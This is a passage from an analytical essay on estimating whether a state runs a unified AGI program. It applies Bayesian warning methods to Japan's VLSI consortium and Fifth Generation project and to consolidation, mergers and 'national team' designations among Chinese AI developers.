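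Sincere denials can be weak evidence too. Japan's naval war plan of November 1941 described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia in accurate detail but left out Pearl Harbor, which commanders discussed only by word of mouth. A Chinese researcher who says there is no central program may not know whether one exists. Grabo doubted that probability methods would help much against deception. She thought they might make analysts more vulnerable to it, because a good deception supplies many reliable-looking items that all favor the wrong answer.

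An analyst can guard against self-deception by writing down in advance what would count as evidence against a program. She might commit to lowering her estimate if, within a year, a lab outside the supposed program completes a frontier training run on its own chips, or if several competing companies receive large shares of the newest chips. She should also record the likelihood ratio she assigns to each observation. Otherwise she may treat closed labs as proof of a secret program and open labs as cover for one, and then no observation could lower her estimate.

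### False precision

Many analysts dislike putting numbers on such judgments. Grabo shared some of their doubts, writing that arithmetic cannot repair poor information and can make it look more accurate than it is. An analyst who is uncomfortable with the result can also adjust the ratios until the answer matches his initial judgment.

The historical trials that Grabo reports modestly support the method. One study applied Bayes' rule to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba in mid-September, and even odds by the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered them. Another study gave odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a major Chinese intervention in Korea as of mid-November 1950. Grabo believed that the best-informed warning analysts would have given odds as high as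 5 to 1 at the time, without the formula. She also cautioned that such studies make the method look better than it is, since nobody can recreate the pressure and confusion of a live crisis.

Still, analysts who avoid numbers usually fall back on vague words. Sherman Kent, who worked on American national estimates, found that even colleagues who had drafted estimates together understood words like "probable" quite differently. If one analyst says 10 percent and another 60 percent, they can see that they disagree and find out whether they chose different base rates or read a particular sign differently. Grabo listed this among the benefits of the method, but she thought the greatest was that it makes analysts examine the evidence more thoroughly and objectively. She thought it hardly mattered whether the final figure was 65 or 75 percent.

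An analyst should guard against false precision by varying the inputs and reporting the range of results. For the state fund's purchase, any likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2 raises an estimate of 5 percent to between 6 and 10 percent, so it is quite safe to conclude that the purchase proves little. The result for the canceled training run is much less stable because it depends on how often such a cancellation would happen without a program. The example set this frequency at 0.02, which raised the estimate to 57 percent. A frequency of 0.1 would raise it only to 21 percent, and 0.01 would raise it to 72 percent. Reporting only the 57 percent would imply that the analyst knows the frequency, though she has probably never seen such a cancellation.

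## Japan's chip consortium and Fifth Generation project, and how they were read abroad

Analysts can check this method on a finished case whose records are largely open. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason, translate and understand speech. It is probably the closest past case to a state AGI program. American and European observers had to judge it from announcements, visits and press reports, much as analysts now judge China. Many of them had in mind an earlier Japanese success, a consortium of chip makers.

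### The VLSI consortium

In the 1970s Japan's computer makers were small next to IBM, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to combine them. In 1971 it forced six companies into three pairs: Hitachi with Fujitsu, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, drew on interviews and internal records and found that the partners never cooperated closely in production or sales, and all six stayed largely independent.

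In 1975 a rumor spread that IBM would soon sell a "future system" built on very large scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more transistors onto each chip. A leader of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party complained that Japan had "too many computer makers" to cope with IBM, and the party demanded a joint laboratory. Even MITI was skeptical, and the companies objected but gave in because they wanted the subsidies. IBM had abandoned its Future System project earlier that year, so the consortium was partly a response to a foreign program that Japan had misread.

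Accounts differ on whose idea the program was. Sakakibara credits the party. The US National Academies report that others credit MITI officials and the heads of MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* credits Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor. If historians with access to the participants can't agree on who started the program, a foreign observer should be careful about naming the person or office in charge of one.

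The VLSI Technology Research Association ran from fiscal 1976 to fiscal 1979. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, and it spent about 70 billion yen, or $288 million at the time. Sakakibara puts the government's share at 30 billion yen in interest-free loans, about 43 percent. The museum's figure is 29 billion yen, while the National Academies put the share at 60 percent. In all three accounts, the companies paid a large part of the cost.

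About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five firms, worked in a joint laboratory in a wing of NEC's research center. Three of their six teams worked on ways to draw finer circuits on silicon. The joint laboratory handled only "common and basic" technology, such as drawing methods and the quality of silicon crystals. Two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba, did work closer to a product. These were mainly groups scattered among the companies' own sites, and little information passed between them. According to the National Academies, most of the consortium's research took place in the companies' separate laboratories.

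The firms remained rivals throughout. They spent half a year arguing over where to put the joint laboratory and about a year choosing its research topics. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, recalled that they "made no attempt to disguise their hostility". He spent much of the four years drinking with the researchers to get them to talk to each other. Their home companies continued to evaluate them, and they all returned when the project ended. The firms divided the equipment. IBM's Japanese subsidiary later hired Nebashi as an executive.

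The technical results were good. The laboratory developed three kinds of machine that use electron beams to draw lines one micrometer wide or less, and worked out how carbon and oxygen affect silicon. The association filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16 percent of the applications that Sakakibara breaks down had joint inventors from different companies. Foreign suppliers' share of Japan's market for chip-making equipment fell from 70 or 80 percent to about 50 percent in 1980.

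It is less clear how much credit the consortium deserves for Japan's later success in memory chips. The Computer History Museum's *1978* credits the government's VLSI work and the commercial phase that followed for Japan's lead in memory chips of 64K and larger in the 1980s. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, said it had let Japan catch up with IBM. But the chairman of Texas Instruments said his company could afford such spending alone, and Bell Laboratories was reportedly committing 1,500 people to VLSI, fifteen times the joint laboratory's staff. By one estimate, the consortium spent a quarter to a third of its money on equipment from the United States.

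The firms also didn't need to keep collaborating. A speaker quoted in a later National Academies report said there was virtually no collaboration in the Japanese chip industry during the 1980s, when it dominated memory. The consortium probably helped all five firms learn the same difficult manufacturing methods sooner, and it helped create local equipment suppliers. The firms then turned those methods into cheap, reliable chips on their own. Nobody can say how far behind they would have been without the consortium.

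### The Fifth Generation project

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 and aimed it at the computers of the 1990s (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and VLSI chips, respectively, while the fifth would differ in function. Its central idea was logical inference from stored knowledge, using a method called logic programming (FGCS Digital Archive, *Aim of the Project*).

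In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for conclusions instead of following spelled-out steps as it would in an ordinary program. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Each such step is an inference. A medical diagnosis might involve thousands of rules and an enormous number of possible chains of inference, which a single processor would have to try one at a time. A parallel inference machine has many processors that follow different chains at the same time.

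MITI gave the work to a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), led by Kazuhiro Fuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory. Fuchi borrowed about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from the leading computer companies for three years each. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the staff over the project's life at around 100.

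The Fifth Generation project spent only about half as many yen as early foreign reports implied, but the rise of the yen hid the shortfall in dollar figures. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reported a $450 million commitment from the Japanese government, or about 109 billion yen at that year's rate of about 243 yen to the dollar. Ishikawa gives the final cost as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130. The early figure was never a fixed budget. FGCS Digital Archive's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that the project had three stages and that the money for each depended on earlier results. Over 11 years, spending averaged about 5 billion yen a year, compared with 17.5 billion for the VLSI consortium.

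ICOT built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which calls the system the fastest in the world for its kind of work. But few people wanted a special machine for that kind of work. A June 1992 press report from Tokyo, reproduced by San José State University, described the project as "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its goals and failing to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

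This was partly because ordinary computers became faster and cheaper every year, which weakened the case for special hardware, and partly because programs written for ICOT's machines were hard to use elsewhere. According to the FGCS Digital Archive, some of the released software no longer runs on current computers. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, written by an outside reviewer in 1992, blamed ICOT's decision to fix its duration, phases and hardware milestones in advance, which suits industrial development but not ten years of basic research.

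Some experts deny that the Fifth Generation project failed. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success, mostly because of its effect on software research in Japan and on how governments organize joint research. He conceded that its hopes for speech processing were too high, but argued that in 1982 there was no alternative to logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the world. "Never" seems too strong, since American briefing charts from 1983, citing material from 1981, list international competitiveness among the benefits the Japanese expected.

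### What foreign observers concluded

The most influential foreign account was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. Feigenbaum was a leader in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems in fields such as medicine, and he had many contacts at ICOT. The book argued that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America would be in deep trouble without an organized effort of its own. The publisher's summary described an "all-out effort" by Japan. The home-computing magazine Compute! (1983) considered the book a call to arms, not a plea for trade barriers.

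SAILDART's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), a draft by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was more skeptical. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own specialty, he was told "no-one". He thought the parallel machines were straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work. He doubted the larger aim because it was vague about how intelligent the machines would be and because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He also pointed out that forty people were a tiny part of Japan's computer research.

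McCarthy's forecast has held up very well, and he made it with information available to any invited visitor. Other experts were less careful. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in *Japanese supercomputer technology* (1982) that success "appears likely" for both the Fifth Generation and a separate Japanese project to build fast scientific computers. They feared that American military research might come to depend on foreign machines. The Government of Canada's *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) described building fifth-generation computers as mostly a matter of combining achievements from several areas of technology.

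Declassified American documents show that a White House committee met in January 1983 to discuss Japanese computers and could not agree on a response. According to the CIA's *Supercomputers* (1983), intelligence staff then asked several agencies how likely the Japanese were to succeed, and why they thought so. The staff attached 20 charts. One gave a target of 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second, and another described a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy. These two charts drew on the magazines *BYTE* and *Computerworld*. The charts fairly summarized what the Japanese had announced, but contained almost no evidence about whether anyone could build it.

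CIA analysts wrote an assessment of Japan's prospects, but the government has withheld the 26 pages after its cover note, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessment was right. The released answers show that the CIA had no supercomputer and no firm plans to buy one, and that its staff mainly wanted machines for ordinary calculation. The agency's main worry was security, a concern that made sense whether or not Japan had a unified program. In a February 1983 memo, it said that foreign computers would make it more vulnerable to manipulation by a hostile intelligence service.

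According to a briefing in the CIA files, by March the intelligence staff wanted the director of central intelligence to support federal help for American companies developing a "fifth generation supercomputer". The phrase combined two Japanese projects with different purposes. The scientific computer project, due to run from 1982 to 1989 and cost about $200 million, was meant to produce computers that did arithmetic very quickly. The Fifth Generation project was meant to produce computers that drew conclusions from stored knowledge, so success in either project would have been little evidence of success in the other.

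Several agencies also used the Japanese plans to support their own requests. The Energy Department, whose laboratories held 36 percent of the supercomputers in the United States, noted that Japan was aiming for machines 100 times as powerful as current ones by 1990, and it asked for incentives to reach 200 times by 1989. Robert Cooper, who directed DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, disagreed with the general alarm. He wrote that Japan could take the whole supercomputer market without affecting defense research. The intelligence official who forwarded his letter wrote that he could not support Cooper's views or even explain them.

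### The responses

Cooper had also advised waiting a year before deciding whether AI research needed more coordination. By July 1983, *Computerworld* had run the headline "DARPA Chief Touts U.S. Super Computer Project" (listed in a bibliography released by the Nautilus Institute, 2012). DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which began that year, spent about $1 billion over the next decade on chips, parallel computers and military AI. Japan's projects helped persuade Congress to fund the program. But DARPA had already told the White House in January that it expected to need fast machines for AI, so it would probably have asked for some of this money anyway.

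American companies also copied what they took to be the Japanese method. A group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium with a budget of tens of millions of dollars a year, and chose Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, to lead it. Miyata (1999), in *The Case Study of Research Consortia in the U. S. Electronics Industry*, treats MCC as one of four consortia that American firms formed to compete with Japan. Such ventures were risky under antitrust law because a company that lost a private lawsuit had to pay triple damages. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which told courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limited the penalty to actual damages if the companies had registered the research.

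Britain's Alvey program had a five-year budget of about £350 million from government and industry. The European Community's ESPRIT program planned to spend about 1.5 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, in its first five years, with participants paying half. Counting industry's share, Alvey, ESPRIT and Strategic Computing each cost more than the entire Fifth Generation project.

### The five features in both projects

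Neither Japanese project had most of the features of a single national effort. Research money and staff are the scarce resource in this comparison, since neither project depended on a large stock of chips.

| Feature | VLSI consortium | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| One command over rival labs | Company managers chose the joint topics; each firm ran its other research | ICOT directed its own work; the companies directed theirs |
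| Most key resources reserved | A large budget, but company labs did most of the work | A tiny part of Japan's computer research |
| Researchers moved | About 100 on loan, most for the full four years; all returned | Forty at first, on three-year loans; they then returned |
| Rival work stopped | No; the firms kept competing | No; the firms kept developing their own computers |
| Results closed | Partly; in 1980 MITI offered patent licenses to American firms after complaints | No; open conferences, a journal in English and free software |

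Even within the Japanese state, more than one body was developing chips. NTT, the national telephone monopoly, had a VLSI project before MITI did. The CIA's *Nippon Telegraph and Telephone* (January 1984) described NTT in its subtitle as the "cornerstone" of the country's electronics industry. An observer who followed only MITI would have missed much of what the government was doing.

An analyst in 1983 could have sensibly estimated the probability of a single national effort with the method described earlier. Sakakibara counts about forty research associations that MITI was subsidizing when the VLSI consortium began. Apart from the consortium, none had a joint laboratory. Treating them as forty cases with no single national effort gives a starting estimate of 1/42, or about 2.4 percent. If a central institute with borrowed staff had a probability of 0.9 under a single effort and 0.5 otherwise,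 because the VLSI consortium had made the arrangement popular, the estimate would rise to about 4 percent. ICOT also held open conferences and welcomed foreign scientists. If this had a probability of 0.2 under a single effort and 0.8 otherwise, the estimate would fall to about 1 percent. With the same evidence, an analyst who started at 20 percent would finish at about 10 percent.

This is only a weak test of the method, because sensible numbers are easy to choose when the answer is known. No single effort existed in this case, so a method that always gave a low number would also have passed. But the inputs don't depend on hindsight, because in 1983 McCarthy recorded the borrowed engineers, their small number and the open conferences.

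### What they got right and wrong

The project existed, its aims were as ambitious as the alarmed observers claimed, and its parallel machines eventually worked. The observers were also right to take Japanese industry seriously. A study published by the U.S. Congress cites warnings from the late 1970s that American chip makers would soon face intense Japanese competition, and they did.

Foreign observers' most basic mistake was to treat Japan's announced aim as a capability. Nobody in 1983 knew how to build a machine with common sense, and a government target did not change that. Similarly, any plan that names AGI as a goal is evidence of what officials want, and it may lead to real spending, but it is very weak evidence of how close their researchers are to building AGI.

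The project's engineers were employees of competing firms and would return to them after three years, but many observers also mistook this lending of staff for a merger of the companies. In October 1982, *Fortune* headlined an article on the project "Here Comes Computer Inc." The earlier VLSI consortium had already shown that such loans did little to end the rivalry between firms. An analyst can tell a loan from a merger by asking who evaluates and promotes the researchers, whether they return to their companies, and who owns the results. In the VLSI consortium, the home companies evaluated the researchers, and all of them returned.

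The third error was to assume that the chip consortium's success would carry over to a very different problem. Sakakibara's own explanation of that success was that the chip makers had a deadline, a clear target in IBM's expected machine, and plenty of promising ideas for making finer circuits, which a hundred people could test systematically. The Fifth Generation had a deadline but no agreed measure of success, and for common sense and speech it lacked ideas that were ready to test. Yet Sakakibara, writing in 1983, described the consortium as the model for the new project without asking whether it would suit.

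This distinction matters for AGI, though it may favor the alarmists this time. If progress depends mostly on more chips and better engineering, a state that pools resources could repeat the success of the VLSI consortium. If it depends on discoveries that nobody can plan, pooling could repeat the Fifth Generation's mistake of committing everyone to one approach too early. An analyst who believes larger models will lead to AGI should therefore worry more about state consolidation than one who doesn't.

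### Whether the alarm was useful anyway

Some people think the overreaction did more good than harm. McCarthy noticed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur their colleagues and governments, and the money that followed paid for much research in AI and parallel computing. Treleaven credits the project with changing how governments around the world organize joint research. American interest lasted for years. Eight years after ICOT opened, Hane (1990) examined for the US Energy Department how Japan ran its cooperative programs.

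McCarthy complained that the hope of quick applications was drawing too many students away from basic research, and he warned that a project modeled on the Apollo moon program would cut off the work that might turn out to matter. The VLSI consortium became a grievance in trade disputes. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Americans attacked it as "targeting", meaning state help for one chosen industry.

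The research spending was probably worthwhile, but that doesn't mean the forecast behind it was right. Funding computer science is a sensible precaution even if the foreign threat turns out to be small. The harm from a false alarm, *F*, was low, so even a low probability of a real threat was enough to justify acting. A government that responds to reports of a rival AGI program by merging its own labs or weakening safety rules faces a much larger *F*, so it needs better evidence than Western governments had in 1983.

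## Mergers and failures among Chinese model developers

Two of China's six best-known AI startups have stopped training large general-purpose models since 2024. If others follow, the country's chips and researchers will be concentrated in fewer organizations. Either a national program or an ordinary market shakeout would have that result. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out how each lab came to stop training these models and what happened to its researchers and chips.

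### The six tigers

By early 2025 the Chinese press was using the name "six little tigers" for six startups that had raised large sums to build models: Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot AI, StepFun and 01.AI. Caixin (2025) put the value of each of the first four at more than 20 billion yuan. The label left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and the National Bureau of Asian Research's *China’s Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* lists a seventh startup, Model Best, in the same group. A fall from six tigers to four therefore doesn't mean that China has lost a third of its labs.

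01.AI was the first to give up large-scale pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. According to TechNode, its founder, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, announced in January 2025 that the company would stop pre-training trillion-parameter models and build smaller, faster ones that could make money. Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) dates the change to mid-2024. Baichuan began cutting its investment in base models at the end of 2024 and turned to healthcare.

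DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) attributes the tigers' diverging paths to the shock of DeepSeek's success. But Caixin dates the start of both retreats to before DeepSeek released R1, so the cost of training was probably already pushing the two companies to retreat. Neither company has closed, and UDN's *月之暗面傳啟動港股IPO 最快第4季掛牌* lists 01.AI among the companies preparing to sell shares.

In 2025 Moonshot looked like the next developer to fail because its Kimi assistant had lost most of its users, but the company's valuation rose sharply within a year. Kimi had 36 million monthly users in November 2024 and 9.67 million the following September, according to Caixin. The company chose to put 80 percent of its effort into basic model research, and in July 2025 it released K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion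 in July 2026, according to UDN. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* puts the company's valuation in its final private round at about $50 billion.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, with Zhipu raising $558 million and MiniMax $620 million, according to The Telegraph India's *From DeepSeek to Doubao 2.0*. Both are growing quickly and losing a lot of money. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times that of a year earlier, but it spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development (The Standard, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, 2026). Its net loss shrank, but its adjusted loss, which leaves out certain accounting items, grew by 12 percent.

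MiniMax (2026) reported an adjusted loss of $293 million for the same half-year, more than double the loss a year earlier, and a cash balance of $1.32 billion. If the adjusted loss is a fair guide to spending, the cash would last a little over two years at that rate. Li Di, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), explains that growth has not solved the problem because a model uses chips and electricity for every answer, whereas an app can serve its ten-millionth user at almost no extra cost.

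StepFun, the sixth tiger, supplies models to phone and car makers. It raised more than 20 billion yuan in two rounds in 2026, partly from electronics manufacturers, according to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), and was preparing to list in Hong Kong. On November 24, the anti-corruption authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party chief, who had promoted the city's AI companies. StepFun halted its listing soon afterwards, according to two people cited in The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026).

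By early December 2026, two of the six tigers had left large-scale pre-training, two had gone public, and two remained private with plenty of new funding. The stated reasons for leaving were commercial. They are easy to believe because even the successful tigers lose more than they earn, though companies can use a commercial reason to hide an official order.

### A forecast of three survivors

In March 2025 Lee, an industry insider, predicted that China's model developers would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and that xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would dominate in the United States. He reasoned that investors in both countries were moving from costly foundation models to applications. His reasoning did not depend on a Chinese state program, so a later drop to three Chinese labs would not by itself show that one exists.

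So far the market has become more crowded. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the smartphone maker Xiaomi and the food delivery company Meituan had launched their own large models. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three newcomers from other parts of the tech industry and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The third, alongside Xiaomi and Meituan, appears to be the game company miHoYo. Xiaomi's and Meituan's investment arms were among the backers of Chinese AI startups in 2024, so two of the startups' potential investors are now their competitors.

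Some of these newcomers are serious competitors. Caixin (2026) reported in March that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro third among Chinese models and seventh in the world. The older startups also remain competitive. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) found developers moving further into very large models, helped by lower costs and eager investors. Moonshot, which was not one of Lee's three, had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

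Lee may still prove right. TechNode gives no deadline for his forecast, and several of the companies that have defied it depend on investors' patience. He also had an interest in the idea that pre-training was for giants, because he had just taken his own company out of it. But twenty months later, at least as many new developers had entered as tigers had left.

### What 80,000 closures do and don't count

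Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese financial commentators cite a figure of roughly 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Such counts usually come from business registration records, and a company can register as an AI business without ever training a model. It might resell another firm's chatbot, install cameras or have no product at all.

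A second set of records also suggests that the figure has little to do with frontier labs. Since 2023 developers have had to file every public-facing AI model with regulators before launch. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found a little more than 6,000 records in the register up to November 2025. Even if every record belonged to a different company that has since closed, no more than about 8 percent of the 80,000 dissolved companies could have had a model on the register by then. Only a tiny number of those could have afforded a frontier training run.

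Wang thinks industrial policy is a more likely cause of the closures than an impending market correction. The state financed many new companies in solar power and electric vehicles, and she sees the same strategy in AI. On this view, a wave of failures is a normal result of funding too many startups, and it could leave a few strong firms that no official chose in advance.

### Measuring concentration

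Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000.

Caixin reports that ByteDance had 37.5 percent of China's model-as-a-service market, in which customers pay to use models through the cloud, in the first half of 2025. Alibaba and Baidu came next, but without their shares an analyst can only find the limits of the index. ByteDance alone contributes 37.5², or about 1,406, and if all its rivals were tiny the total would be barely higher. Since ByteDance was the leader, no rival can have had more than 37.5 percent, so the most concentrated possibility is a second company of equal size and a third with the remaining 25 percent:

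37.5² + 37.5² + 25² ≈ 3,438

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The market was therefore about as concentrated as one with three to seven such companies.

That is fairly concentrated, but the index doesn't show how the market became so. If two companies with shares of 20 and 10 percent merge, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 10, or 400, whether their owners wanted the deal or a minister ordered it. The index also measures sales, while a national program would concentrate training. And the numbers go out of date quickly. The whole market was worth 1.29 billion yuan in that half-year, while Zhipu alone earned 825 million yuan from comparable services in the first half of 2026, though some of that may have come from customers abroad.

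### The warning against disorderly competition

On August 29, 2025, Zhang Kailin, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI. Fortune reported that Zhang was talking about provinces, which the government wanted to develop AI according to their own strengths without duplicating one another's work. Out of context, the remark could be mistaken for notice of forced mergers. In July, Xi Jinping had cautioned local governments against investing too much. Similar enthusiasm for electric vehicles had already produced too many factories and falling prices.

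The commission did not specify which part of the industry had too much investment, though Fortune suggested data centers as a likely candidate. At the same briefing, officials promised more support for private companies so that more "dark horses" could emerge, probably meaning startups like DeepSeek. They also spoke of an "orderly flow" of talent and capital. Chinese planners use such language about many industries, so it is not strong evidence of a plan to reassign researchers to a national program. The commission did not name any lab that should close or merge.

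Events after the warning are better evidence than its wording. Xiaomi released three large models in March 2026, nearly seven months after the warning. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, which Chinese companies can do only with clearance from the securities regulator. A government that wanted to absorb these companies would be unlikely to help them raise money from outside shareholders. The warning itself should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because officials worried about waste would have issued it with or without an AGI program.

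### How the state merges companies

Chinese officials have experience directing mergers. SASAC, the commission that holds the state's shares in central enterprises, oversaw 196 of them when it began work in 2003, and mergers have since reduced the number to about 100. One merger created CRRC from CNR and CSR, two train makers that had been undercutting each other in bids for foreign contracts. In a typical case, the cabinet approves the plan, the state's shares in both groups pass to a single parent company, and the Communist Party chooses that company's leaders, though combining the factories and offices can take years.

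Leadership appointments can be an early sign of a merger. In 2018 the party put Ning Gaoning, chairman of the chemicals group Sinochem, in charge of its rival ChemChina as well, and the two groups merged in 2021. If one person took charge of two competing AI labs that were still legally separate, analysts should take it very seriously, especially because SASAC cannot make such appointments at private labs.

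Even companies with strong state connections sometimes fail to merge. In May 2025 Hygon, which designs server processors and AI chips, announced a plan to absorb its largest shareholder, the supercomputer maker Sugon, through a share swap. Both have ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the deal looked like a consolidation of China's computing hardware. The companies abandoned it that December, citing its complexity and changed market conditions. If the cabinet had ordered the merger for a national program, those difficulties probably would not have stopped it.

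The government established China National Data Group in 2026, with backing from state telecom and power companies, to develop and sell data resources, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. It is SASAC's newest AI-related company and does not hold a lab.

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a forced merger of Chinese frontier labs. This only slightly lowers the probability of a single national program, because a state can direct labs without merging them. Suppose the probability of a visible forced merger by now is 0.3 if such a program exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. The absence of a visible merger then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 divided by 0.99, or about 0.71, which lowers an estimate of 5 percent to about 3.6 percent.

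### Tests for the next merger or exit

When another lab merges or drops out, an analyst can ask who proposed the move, where its staff and chips went, whether new companies can still enter the market, and why the lab stopped training models.

Officials can disguise the origin of a deal by asking two companies to present it as their own idea. Official approval is weak evidence of state direction, because large mergers normally need it. A negotiated price is better evidence of a market deal. For example, Meituan bought the model startup Light Years Beyond in June 2023 for $233.7 million in cash and took on about $50.7 million of its debt, according to Tech Buzz China Insider. The startup's founder, Wang Huiwen, was also a co-founder of Meituan. Private interests are enough to explain the purchase, and it did not stop any other lab from training models.

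Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, has moved between labs as researchers do in a shakeout. She worked at Alibaba and then contributed to DeepSeek's V2 model before joining Xiaomi in November 2025. Labs can also get chips by contract. *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* (Leung, 2026) reports a deal giving Moonshot access to roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, its investor and competitor. In a directed merger, by contrast, whole teams should move together, along with their chips, to one organization that is also receiving teams from other labs.

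The entry of new developers is harder to reconcile with a single national program. The state could easily keep newcomers out through its requirement to file models before launch, but it has let Xiaomi and Meituan in. A government collecting scarce chips for one program would have little reason to let a phone maker and a delivery company use them for rival models. It might tolerate small entrants as cover, so the size of entrants' training runs matters more than the number of entrants.

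Why a lab stopped training would be the most useful fact to know, but in China a lack of money doesn't rule out state involvement. According to Wang, state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, so officials could cut off a lab's funding without ordering it to stop. An analyst should check whether the lab could have raised private money and whether officials discouraged willing investors. A chip shortage can also delay a solvent lab, as reportedly happened with Zhipu's releases in late 2026.

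This test is easier to apply now that Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the stock market and publish accounts, which show roughly how much each has left to spend. If MiniMax stopped training large models while it still had access to chips and more than a billion dollars in cash, a lack of money would be a poor explanation.

StepFun may become the hardest case. If the halted listing eventually leaves it unable to pay for training, a political event will have caused its exit, although nobody will have ordered the company to stop. Christopher Beddor, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, regards such trouble as an unavoidable risk of doing business in China, because investigators review every major project a fallen official took part in. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市*, almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support, whether for introductions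 to investors or for a chance to show its technology. That suggests labs depend on local patrons rather than answer to a single command. The evidence for a national program would be stronger if StepFun's researchers and chips then went to a lab Beijing had chosen, especially if private buyers had offered more.

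## "National team" designations and joint training projects

A government can bring AI labs together without merging them, either by naming a "national team" or by paying rivals to train a model jointly. Most of the firms given the "national team" title in China and South Korea kept their own chips, staff and models, although both approaches can look like the start of a single program.

### China's open innovation platforms

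In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to lead AI development in different fields: Baidu in autonomous driving, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging, and iFlytek in speech. *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent AI national team* (Meng and Dai) described them as the country's first batch of AI champions. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, including Huawei for basic software and hardware, Xiaomi for smart homes, and JD.com for supply chains (Zhao 2019, *China adds Huawei, Hikvision to national AI innovation platform*).

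Each of the fifteen companies had to build an "open innovation platform", a collection of software, datasets and tools that smaller companies could use. In return, it got official endorsement and access to public data and projects. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) gives examples: Baidu got space to test its cars, Tencent got public medical data, and iFlytek was able to work with the courts.

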